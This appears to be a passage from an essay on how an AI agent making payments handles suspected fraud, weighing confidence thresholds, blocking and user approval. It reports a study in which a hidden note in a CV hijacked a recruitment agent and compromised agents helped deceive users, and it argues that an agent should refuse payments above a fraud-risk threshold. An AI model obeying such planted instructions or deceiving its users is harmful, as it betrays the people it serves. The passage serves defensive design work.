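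The other experiment, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, shows the limits of this approach. Software applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to the confidence each model stated. All ten models scored better on a very hard exam with high penalties. GPT-5 mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The models were overconfident, so even a sound rule let through too many wrong answers. An outside check that relies on an agent's estimates of fraud risk would have the same weakness if those estimates were too low.

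Forcing a model's answer to match its reasoning can introduce more errors than it corrects. Li, Krishnan and Padman found this on multiple-choice questions when users pressured the models. The reasoning mentioned both the user's wrong suggestion and the right answer, and the new answer sometimes followed the suggestion. Blocking the action avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to produce a better decision.

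### Asking the user to approve

Asking users to approve an agent's actions hands the decision back to people, who also comply despite doubts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one of nine scenarios, a hidden note in a CV led a recruitment agent to favour a candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and those aware of a risk often did not act to protect themselves. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent because people took them as a sign of openness.

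These results don't predict how people would respond to an honest agent that explains its concern. The compromised agents were helping to deceive their users, whereas an honest one could point out the private payee. Its user may also have time to think and no scammer on the line, unlike Mr A. The user loses that advantage if a scammer has sent them to the site and told them what to expect. Ash asked the wrong person for approval. An agent's request must reach its owner, through a channel that neither the site nor a stranger can imitate.

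Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that warnings work best when they interrupt people and are easy to verify. A "Continue?" box interrupts but gives the user nothing to check. A better message for the rental would include the payee's name, a note that the $150 does not count towards the rent, and an independent way to contact the owner. Asking about every purchase would make the warnings less effective, because users would learn to approve without reading.

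The earlier calculation for the rental assumed that users always answer correctly. Suppose instead that they approve half of the fraudulent payments and all of the honest ones. Asking is still better than paying once the chance of fraud is above 4%, but it is better than refusing only when that chance is below about 38%, down from 94% in the earlier calculation. Above about 38%, the agent should stop and explain why, and a user who still wants to pay can do so personally.
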